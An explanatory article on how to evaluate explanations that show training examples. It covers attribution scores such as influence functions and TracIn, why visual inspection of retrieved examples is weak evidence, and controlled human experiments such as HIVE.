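# How to evaluate explanations that show training examples

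## What these explanations show and what they claim

An example-based explanation accounts for one of a machine-learning model's predictions by showing one or more of the examples it was trained on. Most other explanation methods point to parts of the input, such as the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence. Researchers usually call the field training data attribution, and they also use it to debug models, choose training data and trace a fact in a language model's output back to a source. The methods compute quite different things, but a handful of retrieved pictures looks much the same whichever method found them, so a reader can easily draw a conclusion about the model that the method cannot support.

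Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts photographs into classes such as "cat", "dog" and "ship", labels a new photograph "cat", and an explanation method displays three photographs of cats from the training data as the reason. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) includes real displays of this kind for a cat from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each of the three methods tested retrieved mostly cats as the images in favour of the prediction and mostly dogs as the images against it. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) puts the message to the user into words: the model takes the image for a cat "because similar images I saw in the past were also cat". That sentence is easy to follow, but "because" could mean several things, and which of them holds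 depends partly on how the method chose the images.

### How a method picks the images

A training example is one item of the data the model learned from, here a photograph and its label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, a large set of numbers, to reduce the loss, which is a measure of error. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If the model gives the label "cat" a probability of 90% for a cat photograph, the loss is about 0.1, and at 10% it is about 2.3. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

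For a given prediction, an explanation method gives every training example an attribution score. In *quanda*, a paper on their software for testing such methods, Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) note that this score is also called influence, importance, representer value or similarity. The method then shows the k examples with the highest scores, which is called top-k retrieval; k is 3 in the cat case. Hanawa and colleagues retrieve only the highest-scoring example, while *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) uses 1, 5, 10 and 25 as sizes that a person can still take in.

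One family of scores compares hidden representations. On its way through the network a photograph becomes a list of numbers at each layer. Write x for the test photograph, z for a training example, and h(x) and h(z) for their lists, often from the last layer before the output. Two common scores are:

- Distance: −‖h(x) − h(z)‖²
- Cosine: h(x) · h(z) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(z)‖)

The dot stands for the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists), and ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a list pictured as an arrow. The distance score favours photographs whose representations lie close together, while the cosine score favours those whose representations point the same way, whatever their lengths.

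The other family uses gradients. Let g(x) and g(z) be the gradients of the loss on the two photographs. The test photograph has no label, so the method uses the predicted one, and the score is about the output "cat" even if the animal is a fox.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, started from a question about absence: what would the model predict if it had never had this training example? Retraining once per example would take far too long, so they borrowed an approximation from robust statistics. Give z a slightly larger weight ε in the training loss. The best parameters then shift by −H⁻¹g(z) per unit of ε, where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the shift by the test gradient gives the change in the test loss. With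 the sign turned round, so that a high score marks a helpful example, the result is:

- Influence function: g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Removing one of n training examples amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n, so the formula predicts that the loss on the test photograph would rise by the score divided by n. Koh and Liang interpret the Hessian term as the other training examples' resistance to a change in the parameters. If a change barely raises the loss on those examples, a single example can shift the parameters a lot. The derivation assumes that the parameters are exactly at the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Deep networks do not meet that condition, and only retraining can show how accurate the estimate is for them.

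TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, follows the training run itself. Suppose one step of training uses the photograph z, with step size η. The parameters change by −η g(z), and to a first approximation the loss on the test photograph falls by η g(x) · g(z). As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a positive dot product therefore means that the step on z reduces the test loss, and a negative one that it increases it. Adding up the steps that used z gives its score. Replaying every step is impractical, so Garima and colleagues sum over checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that engineers save during training:

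- Gradient dot product: g(x) · g(z)
- TracIn over checkpoints i: Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ(x) · gᵢ(z)

The idealised version trains on one example at a time and measures the actual change in test loss at each step. The scores of all training examples then add up to the total fall in test loss over that one training run.

The last of the common scores divides out the lengths of the gradients, so that a photograph with a large loss, and hence usually a long gradient, gains nothing from that:

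- Gradient cosine: g(x) · g(z) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(z)‖)

A toy calculation shows how much these scores can disagree. Suppose a model has two parameters, the test gradient is (2, 1), and training photographs A and B have gradients (1, 0.5) and (3, −1). The dot product ranks B above A, by 5 to 2.5, but the cosine reverses the order, with 1 for A and about 0.71 for B. Now suppose the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so that H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. The influence function then gives A a score of 0.7 and B a score of −0.4, so B counts as harmful to the prediction even though it had the higher dot product.

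Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, point out that a gradient method can use the same scores to retrieve either the most helpful examples, which have the most positive scores, or the most influential ones, which have the largest scores regardless of sign. Under the second rule, a photograph shown to explain the answer "cat" may have pushed the model away from that answer.

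### Influence and similarity

In evaluation, influence means the change in a model's output or loss that would follow from removing or reweighting a training example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines the field's goal this way. In their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) add that this change depends on the architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and the random seed. Measuring it exactly can require repeating all of training, so most methods only estimate it. Garima and colleagues instead use "influence" to mean how much an example reduced the loss during one training run.

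A similarity explanation picks training examples close to the test input under some measure, with no claim about the effect of removing them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) provide their language model Steerling-8B with a search for the training texts whose representations are nearest to that of its output, and they write, "We do not claim training influence". According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), however, retrieval by similarity rests on the assumption that the nearest training examples also had the greatest influence.

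The assumption has some basis, because similarity is one ingredient of influence, but other factors can outweigh it. Koh and Liang's influence formula for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, contains a dot product between the two inputs. The inverse Hessian reweights that dot product, and the formula multiplies it by factors that depend on whether the labels agree and how badly the model fits each example. Koh and Liang also tested a network that tells dogs from fish. For a photograph that the network correctly labelled a fish, some of the training images with the most helpful scores were dogs, which the model represented very differently from the fish. The scores are estimates, so the case illustrates what influence can look like but doesn't prove how those dog images affected the prediction.

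Conversely, a language model's behaviour can be insensitive to a training text that resembles the query, as *LoRIF* (2026) observes. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about general visual similarity for models that generate images.

### Four claims in one display

Somebody who puts three cats beside the answer "cat" may be claiming any of the following:

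1. Removing these examples from the training data would change the prediction.
2. The model represents these examples as similar to the test photograph.
3. The examples look convincing to a user.
4. The examples help a user do a task, such as noticing when the model is wrong.

Suppose the cat's owner took ten photographs in a row. Nine ended up in the training data, the tenth is the test photograph, and the method displays three of the nine. The model very probably represents these three as similar to the test photograph, and few users would object to them. But if all three are deleted and the model is retrained, the prediction probably won't change, because the model can learn the same thing from the six near copies that remain. Garima and colleagues raise this objection to measuring an example's importance by removing it: deleting one of several copies is likely to have no effect, even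 though the copies together matter. Anyone who claims that removal would change the prediction has to specify which set of examples to remove, and the claim can be tested by retraining without that set.

An explanation for the answer "cat" might include a dog from the training data. If the model learned to tell cats from dogs using that example, removing it might well change the answer, but a user who sees a dog beside the word "cat" will take it for a mistake.

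Checking a claim about which examples the model represents as similar requires no retraining. Madsen and colleagues argue that the claim holds by construction when retrieval uses the same encoder that feeds the prediction. They are right, but a model can represent similarity in more than one way. Schoenegger and Roth build three representations from the internal states of a single language model: the state at the last token (a word or piece of a word), the average over all tokens, and a summary of the attention patterns. Each can produce different neighbours, so the claim is incomplete until its author names the layer and the measure. A method that compares raw pixels may find three similar-looking cats without using the classifier. The natural check for whether retrieval depends on the model is to alter the model's parameters and see whether the retrieved examples change.

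An experimenter can find out whether the cat photographs convince people by asking them. But a program that ignored the classifier and picked any three clear photographs labelled "cat" might get very good ratings. To find out whether the examples help with a task, an experimenter has to compare how well people do the task with and without them.

An explanation can improve users' performance without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, invent a system that explains a model's output by highlighting random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more sensible, so they get better at judging when to rely on the model, even though the highlights are designed to have nothing to do with its reasoning. An equivalent system for photographs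 would show three clear pictures of cats when the classifier is right and three blurred ones when it is wrong.

In this literature, "task" can also mean a job that uses the scores directly, without a user looking at a display. The documentation of quanda lists tests of this kind, such as finding training examples that the experimenters mislabelled on purpose. Success at finding them shows that the scores are good for cleaning data.

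### Faithfulness, plausibility and ground truth

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. For example-based explanations, faithfulness must also cover training, so here it means how accurately an explanation reflects what the model or its training did. The claims about removal and representation both concern faithfulness, but to different facts, and the near copies above are faithful to one and not the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. Usefulness is separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

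Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can cause harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

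They also ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgment. Madsen and colleagues offer one way to define this precisely. They call an attribution faithful for a given set of interventions if it predicts the effects of those interventions within a given tolerance and if training has prepared the model for the altered states the interventions create. They wrote this definition for changes to a model's inputs and internal variables. For training data, the intervention would be deleting examples and retraining, and the error in the predicted change would measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

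A test of faithfulness therefore needs a ground truth, a right answer that does not depend on the method under test. Retraining can supply one, and so can the way the data is constructed. Suppose experimenters paste a yellow square into some training photographs, label all of those "cat", and then find that the model calls a dog with a yellow square a cat. They then know that a good method should retrieve the training photographs with the square. Ordinary class labels don't provide a ground truth, because three retrieved photographs can all be correctly labeled "cat" and have had no effect on the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human-provided labels as a standard of faithfulness, because these labels record what people think the model should do, while an explanation has to account for the model's errors as well.

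## Why looking at the retrieved examples is weak evidence

A paper that introduces a new attribution method usually has a figure showing a test photograph beside the highest-scoring training photographs, and sometimes the lowest-scoring ones too. The reader sees, for example, a cat matched with other cats and takes this as a sign that the method works. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this an "eye test" and cite five papers from 2017 to 2020 that use it on images. They include Koh and Liang's paper on influence functions, the TracIn paper by Garima and colleagues, and Feldman and Zhang's 2020 study of what neural networks memorise.

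Researchers have raised the same concern about other kinds of explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations. They warn that judging by a few examples tempts authors to pick favourable ones and gives no reliable basis for comparing methods across studies.

### The case against the eye test

Hammoudeh and Lowd write that experiments that judge a method by looking at the examples it retrieves "are unscientific", first because there is no ground truth. Someone who sees three cats retrieved for a picture of a cat can say that the pictures look alike, but has no list of the right pictures to check them against. If two methods retrieve different sets of three cats, looking at them won't reveal which set affected the prediction, or whether either did. This is even harder to judge with large models, where, according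 to the survey, a single training example has a strong effect mainly on unusual predictions, while most predictions depend moderately on many examples acting together. The three pictures shown may therefore be three of several hundred with almost the same effect.

Most readers also don't know the data set well enough to judge the selection. Suppose the test photograph shows an orange cat on a blanket and the method retrieves three orange cats on blankets. This is impressive if the training data contain only three such photographs among thousands of cats, but if they contain four hundred, almost any crude search would find some, and readers can't tell from the figure which is the case.

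A reader also can't see what the method missed. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that many training examples may be much more similar to the test input than the ones shown. For example, the training data might include another photo of the cat in the test image, taken a second later. A similarity explanation that left out this photo would have failed to find the closest match, but the other cats it showed would still look like good matches.

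Their last objection is that confirmation and expectancy biases can affect visual judgement. But judging by eye can mislead even an unbiased reader, as a hypothetical example shows.

### A convincing row without the model

Take a program that never loads the classifier. It treats each photograph as a list of pixel values and measures the distance between the test photograph x and a training photograph z by adding up the squared differences over all pixels p:

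- Pixel distance: Σₚ (xₚ − zₚ)²

The program displays the three training photographs with the smallest distance from the test photograph. These tend to share its colours and composition, so for a dark cat on a white sheet, the program shows dark shapes on pale backgrounds, some of them cats.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes and 10,000 test photographs, and a method retrieves three training photographs for each test photograph. If each retrieved photograph has a 35% chance of belonging to the right class, independently of the others, all three will match in 0.35³ of cases, or about 4.3%. That gives roughly 430 test photographs with three correct matches, and a figure in a paper has room for perhaps five. Some test photographs are easier to match than others, which would raise the number. Picking three training photographs at random would still produce three correct matches for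 about ten test photographs, since 0.1³ × 10,000 = 10.

The program can also use the classifier's output to search only the training photographs that have the predicted label. Every row then agrees with the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong, but the rows still contain no information about how the classifier reached its answer. Changing the classifier's parameters, as the model randomization test does, would not change the results of the original pixel search.

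### Two biases and the studies behind them

Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighting evidence in favour of what one already believes. Expectancy bias shifts what people see or record towards the result they expect. An author who believes in a new method shows confirmation bias by blaming a failed row of retrieved examples on an odd test photograph, and expectancy bias by seeing more resemblance in a row because the new method produced it. The distinction is partly a convention, and psychologists often count expectancy effects among the confirmation biases.

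Hammoudeh and Lowd support their warning with three works from psychology and forensic science. The oldest, Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977), is about peer review. Mahoney sent versions of a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a journal that championed behaviourist psychology. The manuscript described a fictitious experiment on whether rewarding children for a task spoils their interest in it, which behaviourists denied. In one version the results supported the behaviourists. In another, with the same introduction and methods, Mahoney swapped two of the curves so that the results contradicted them.

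Mahoney got 67 reviews back. On a scale from 0 to 6, referees rated the methods 4.2 on average when they liked the results and 2.4 when they didn't. Their average ratings for publication were 3.2 and 1.8, respectively. The manuscript also claimed to divide eight children into groups of three, a mistake Mahoney had overlooked. Only 25% of the referees with agreeable results noticed it, compared with 71.4% of those with disagreeable ones. The groups were small, with 15 referees invited to each, but this is the most telling part of the study because the mistake was a definite error, and how closely the referees checked depended on whether they liked the results.

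Mahoney also found that the referees barely agreed with one another. Their agreement about the quality of the methods was 0.03, where 1 would be perfect, but they had guessed it would be 0.69. People who find a figure of retrieved examples convincing may likewise overestimate how many others would agree with them.

Later work supports the finding but leaves the size of the effect uncertain. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reports a randomized trial with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. The reviewers found more errors and gave lower methods scores when a manuscript reported no difference than when an otherwise identical one reported a positive finding. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a more recent study in which the preference was real but not huge.

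The study of skeletal remains is closer to the eye test because its participants judged by looking. In *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Anthropology*, Nakhaeizadeh, Morgan and Dror (2014) asked 41 people to determine the sex, ancestry and age at death of one skeleton. The participants were "non-novice", according to the journal abstract reprinted in Wrongful Convictions Blog's *New Scholarship Spotlight* (2014). The researchers chose a skeleton whose skull and pelvis showed no clear male or female traits. They told one group beforehand that the remains were male, told another that they were female, and gave a control group no information.

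| What participants heard beforehand | Judged male | Judged female | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| The remains are male | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| The remains are female | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Each group had about fourteen people, so the percentages are rough, but the shift is large. The researchers report similar results for ancestry and age. They chose an ambiguous skeleton because biases are more common in ambiguous cases, so the percentages don't measure how often experts misjudge clear ones.

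The third work, a review by Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) called *The forensic confirmation bias*, begins with Brandon Mayfield, an American whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. Several FBI examiners concluded that the print was his, and an examiner working for his defence agreed. The Spanish authorities then matched it to another man. The examiners had compared the print with a suspect's before analysing it properly on its own. Kassin and colleagues also stress that fingerprint examiners must decide whether two patterns are "sufficiently similar", a standard nobody has defined, and that errors often go unnoticed because nobody knows the right answer for certain.

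Two experiments bear on displays of training examples. Bressan and Dal Martello showed people photographs of an adult and a child and asked how much the faces resembled each other. People who believed the two were related gave higher ratings, even when the belief was false. Rosenthal and Fode told students that the rats they would train to run mazes were either bright or dull, and the supposedly bright rats learned faster. An author's expectations can't change the training photographs, as the students' expectations apparently changed how the rats performed, but the author can keep changing the layer, the score or the number of checkpoints until the rows of retrieved examples look sensible, and then present them as evidence.

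None of these works studied explanations of machine-learning models, so they don't show how often judging retrieved examples by eye goes wrong, or by how much. They are relevant because the situation is similar. A reader compares patterns without a defined standard or a known right answer, after reading in a caption what to expect. The resemblance experiment is the closest match, because people looking at a figure of retrieved examples are also told that two pictures are related before they look for the likeness. Mahoney's referees are a better guide to people who write and review method papers, who may have a stake in the result.

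### Bias in judging explanations

More direct evidence comes from explanations that highlight words in a text. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) studies belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by prior belief instead of by its logical strength. For example, people reject the argument "all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" more often than the same argument about cats, although both are valid.

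The researchers suspected that belief bias also makes explanation methods look more useful than they are. If a model usually gives the answer that people expect, they can predict its answers without learning anything from the explanation. So the researchers compared a good question-answering model with one trained to follow a silly rule, which was to answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. They asked 123 crowd workers to predict which words each model would pick as its answer. Some workers saw no explanation, while others saw words highlighted using plain gradients or integrated gradients, two methods that score words by how strongly the model's output responds to them.

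Without highlights, the workers predicted the silly model's answer 16% of the time and gave the true answer 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's actual answer after every question. Highlights helped, but the better method depended on the model:

| Share of model answers predicted correctly | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good model | 84% | 79% |
| Model with the silly rule | 58% | 69% |

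Integrated gradients would have looked better in a test with only the good model. In a second experiment, 48 workers saw highlights from two models side by side and had to choose the better model. When the choice was between the good model and the silly one, workers were correct 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients. When a mediocre but sensible model replaced the silly one, they were still correct 85% of the time with plain gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is about chance. Half of the comments on integrated gradients in this harder comparison were complaints about irrelevant words. González and colleagues leave open whether those highlights were more faithful than the ones from plain gradients.

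That study tested highlighted words rather than training examples, but a similar problem arises here. Showing training images of cats to explain a correctly classified cat is like running a test with only the good model, because the viewer already knows the right answer and what would count as a sensible reason for it.

People who design a study can make the same mistake. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) reviewed machine-made saliency maps, which mark the words that supposedly mattered to a model, before showing them to participants. They admit they considered a map good when it marked the words they would have marked themselves, and were "disappointed and frustrated" when it didn't. They call this tendency explanation confirmation bias. This is only an anecdote about three people, but they were in much the same position as researchers who inspect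 their own method's output.

In an experiment by Pafla and colleagues, people's ratings of how helpful explanations were turned out to be a poor guide to how well they did. Each of 136 participants decided whether eight answers from an AI system were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 515 of the 544 correct answers, but also 261 of the 544 wrong ones. Those who found the explanations more helpful tended to do slightly worse (a correlation of −0.26), as did those who trusted the system more (−0.38). Part of this comes from the design, because distrust is useful when a system is wrong half the time. Still, participants rated maps from integrated gradients as less helpful than highlights made by people, yet got 81% of their decisions right with the maps, compared with 72% with the human highlights and 79% with no highlights. These differences in accuracy were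 not statistically significant, and Pafla and colleagues say their study was too small to detect small effects.

### When a plausible look misleads

People who look at an explanation judge both the model and the method that explains it at once. Dembinsky and colleagues set out the four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or flawed method for heatmaps, pictures that mark the regions a method identifies as decisive. Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a sofa. A sound model recognises the cat, while a flawed one has learned to associate sofas with the label "cat".

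| | The method is right | The method is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is sound** | The map marks the cat. The viewer trusts both, and is right to. | The map marks the sofa. The viewer suspects a sound model. |
| **The model is flawed** | The map marks the sofa. The viewer may blame a method that found a real fault. | The map marks the cat. The viewer trusts a flawed model. |

According to Dembinsky and colleagues, a plausible-looking map leads to the right conclusion only in the top left case. A viewer who blames the method for a strange map will sometimes be right, but can't tell from the map alone whether the fault lies in the method or the model. The bottom right case is the most dangerous because two errors cancel out and the map looks perfect.

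Training examples distinguish between the four combinations in the table even less well than heatmaps do. If the model learned about sofas from photographs of cats on sofas, a faithful method will retrieve those photographs, but the viewer will see a row of cats, which doesn't look like evidence of a flaw. A useless method applied to a sound model may not retrieve anything strange either, as the pixel search shows. A row of cats is compatible with all four combinations, whereas a plausible heatmap in the sofa example at least narrows them down to two.

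### What inspection is good for

Looking at retrieved examples is still useful, because it takes little effort and can reveal things that nobody thought to measure. If every cat in a row of retrieved examples is lying on a sofa, a researcher might suspect that the model relies on the sofa, and can test this with photographs of cats in gardens and of empty sofas. Koh and Liang's network seemed to draw on images of dogs to recognise a fish, which raises a similar question about what it learned. Pafla and colleagues similarly recommend using saliency maps to explore data, and advise designers not to call them explanations.

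Inspection can also expose gross faults. If a program has mixed up its file numbers and retrieves trucks for every cat, a glance at the results is enough to prompt a check of the code. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a subtler fault in methods that use gradients. Gradient lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between training examples, enough to outweigh direction in a dot product. The same few abnormal photographs may then appear at the top for nearly every test photograph, whether it shows a cat or a ship. Comparing the results for ten test photographs side by side would reveal this, though a figure showing only one might not.

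Even here, looking at the examples is not enough. Hammoudeh and Lowd stress that gradient length significantly affects training, so the recurring photographs may really have changed the model a lot. A ranking that puts them first is then not simply false, but the user learns little from it about any one prediction. Ranking by gradient cosine instead makes the retrieved examples look more sensible, but retraining is needed to test whether it also better predicts what would happen if they were removed.

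### Random cases, blinding and a baseline

The easiest way to make a visual comparison more informative is to choose the test cases at random and fix their number before looking at any results. This prevents anyone from picking five good rows out of 430. It also makes it possible to estimate how often the method produces strange rows. If 30 randomly chosen rows all look sensible, the rate is probably below 10%, because at a 10% rate there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing no strange rows among 30 (0.9³⁰). The sample should include wrong predictions, as Pafla and colleagues urge for studies of explanations in general. HIVE, a protocol for testing visual explanations on people, also includes them.

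Blinding limits the influence of raters' expectations. The people who rate the rows shouldn't know which method produced them, and preferably shouldn't have developed the method. Psychologie Aktuell's *Forensic sciences are fraught with error* reports similar advice from Kassin and colleagues for crime laboratories, which is to shield examiners from everything except the evidence in front of them. The Mayfield case suggests that raters could also write down what they consider important in the test photograph before they see the retrieved ones, so that the row can't shape their idea of what matters. However, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, note that some forensic examiners seem to consider blind testing unnecessary.

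Researchers could measure how much the caption affects ratings. In *The power of contextual effects in forensic anthropology*, a study of bone injuries, Nakhaeizadeh, Hanson and Dozzi put the same fourteen images on three websites, varied the accompanying context and randomly assigned participants to the sites. A similar design would suit retrieved examples. Half the raters would see a row labeled with the name of a new method, the other half would see the identical row labeled with the name of an old one, and any difference in their ratings would come from the name.

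A baseline method shows how much of a good rating is due to the new method. The pixel search is an obvious candidate, and so is a random draw from the training photographs with the predicted label. Suppose blinded raters find 90% of the new method's rows convincing. If they also accept 88% of the random draws, the class label explains nearly all of the high rating. If they accept only 40% of the random draws, the new method has found a resemblance that people can see beyond the label. That result would support the claim that the examples look convincing to users, but not that they affected the prediction.

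## Controlled experiments with people

Training examples that blinded raters find convincing may not help people. To test whether they do, an experimenter gives people a task that they can get wrong and counts their mistakes. The outcome is hard to predict, and *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) notes that studies of explanations have produced mixed results across many domains.

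### How a judgement becomes a measurement

In a simple experiment, a participant sees a photograph, the classifier's label "cat" and three retrieved training photographs, and decides whether the label is correct. The experimenter knows the true label, so can score each decision as right or wrong. A control group does the same task without the retrieved photographs. If the experimenter assigns participants to the groups at random, a difference in accuracy too large to be luck must come from the retrieved photographs. Without a control group, an accuracy of 80% would not show whether the photographs helped, because most people can recognise a cat without them.

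The score people could get without examining the predictions also matters. If half of the predictions are correct, guessing and accepting everything both score 50%, but if 90% are correct, accepting everything scores 90%. A safer measure is the share of correct predictions that people accept minus the share of wrong predictions that they accept. This acceptance gap is zero for people who accept everything, reject everything or toss a coin, and 100 percentage points for people who never make a mistake.

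Participants may also ignore the explanation and rely on what they already know. Experimenters can prevent this by hiding the class names or by choosing a subject that few participants know, such as bird species or invented animals.

The number of participants determines how small an effect the experiment can detect. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and each group has 50 people. The standard error of each group's average is then 25/√50, or about 3.5 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 5 points, so an observed difference of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance.

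Most experiments use one of four tasks:

- **Predicting the model's output.** Participants guess what the model will answer, whether or not the answer is correct. The crowd workers of González and colleagues did this for the model with the silly rule.
- **Telling right predictions from wrong ones.** Participants see one prediction at a time and accept or reject it.
- **Choosing among several explanations.** Participants see explanations for several possible classes and pick the class that the model predicted, or the one that is correct.
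- **Detecting a bias.** Participants say which features the model relies on, such as the sofa in the cat photographs.

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) describes problems with two possible tasks. Predicting a neural network's output can be so hard that nobody does well, whatever the explanation. Asking people whether they would put a model into use can be too lenient a test, since participants in the paper's pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

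### HIVE

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tests four very different kinds of visual explanation with the same two tasks. In the agreement task, participants see one prediction with its explanation and say how confident they are that the prediction is correct. In the distinction task, they see explanations for four possible classes of the same photograph and choose the class they believe is correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The class names stay hidden. Kim and colleagues ran 19 experiments, each with 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Most used photographs of 200 bird species, which few laypeople can tell apart.

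Two of the methods produce heatmaps. GradCAM marks the regions of a photograph that contributed to an ordinary network's prediction, while BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions and displays it. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are classifiers that use prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs. ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes for each species, compares them with regions of the new photograph and predicts the species with the highest weighted sum of similarity scores. ProtoTree follows a decision tree, checking at each step whether one prototype is present in the photograph.

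Both prototype methods therefore explain a single prediction by showing pieces of training examples. Their prototypes are fixed once training ends, whereas a retrieval method searches the whole training set for every photograph.

The table gives the results for birds. The gap is the difference between the two acceptance columns, and the last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

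| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Gap (points) | Correct class chosen out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 33.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that people given an explanation tend to believe the prediction even when it is wrong, which they call confirmation bias. Their data support this conclusion better for some methods than for others. With ProtoPNet, people accepted 53.6% of wrong predictions, but individual scores varied so much (a standard deviation of 35.9 points) that this rate is indistinguishable from chance. With ProtoTree, people accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones, so its training patches barely helped them spot errors.

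GradCAM has a tiny gap but the best score in the distinction task. This seems to be because its heatmaps show which class the model favours, which helps people predict the model's output but not notice when it is wrong. When the model was wrong, participants picked the correct class 26.4% of the time, about what guessing would give, but when asked which class the model had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time.

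Kim and colleagues also compared participants' ratings of how well a prototype matched the photograph with the models' similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, which is practically none. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example decision tree correctly, so poor understanding of decision trees doesn't explain the weak results.

People still liked having explanations. On average, they said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one. After they saw their scores, their ratings of how well they understood the method fell from 3.8 to 3.5.

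HIVE has no group that worked without explanations. Such a group could only have guessed, because the class names were hidden, so Kim and colleagues compare the results with chance instead. The participants weren't bird experts, and they saw simplified displays. A full ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, but people made only the last two decisions themselves. The results might differ for an ornithologist with time to study the full explanation.

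### Nearest neighbours beside a prediction

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports the closest test of the familiar row of retrieved photographs. In the experiment, 320 laypeople accepted or rejected the labels that a network gave to photographs. Half judged photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of animals and objects, and the others judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the network's confidence in it. The control group saw nothing else, one group also saw three training photographs, and the remaining groups each saw one of three types of heatmap.

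The three training photographs explained a single prediction. They were the training photographs of the predicted class nearest to the test photograph, measured by the distance between representations in the network's last convolutional layer, so they are a similarity explanation.

Overall accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1% with the neighbours and 72.4% in the control group. On dogs, the neighbours made people less accurate, at 57.2% against 61.7%, a statistically significant difference. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report a significant advantage for the neighbours over two of the heatmaps but not over the control group.

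Two-thirds of the photographs in the test had wrong labels, half of them because the researchers had altered the image slightly to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, which is more than any group managed on dogs. The acceptance rates are more informative than the overall scores. For the unaltered photographs, half of which had correct labels, they were as follows:

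| | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, control group | 85.6% | 39.2% | 46.4 |
| ImageNet, with neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 52.6 |
| Dogs, control group | 75.1% | 58.3% | 16.8 |
| Dogs, with neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% | 12.6 |

On ImageNet, the neighbours helped people both to accept correct labels and to reject wrong ones. On dog photographs, they made people accept more correct and more wrong labels, and the increase was larger for wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when the network confuses two everyday classes, the retrieved photographs often look different from the test photograph, so people notice the mistake. When it confuses two breeds, they suggest, the retrieved dogs may look almost identical to the test dog, and laypeople take the likeness as confirmation.

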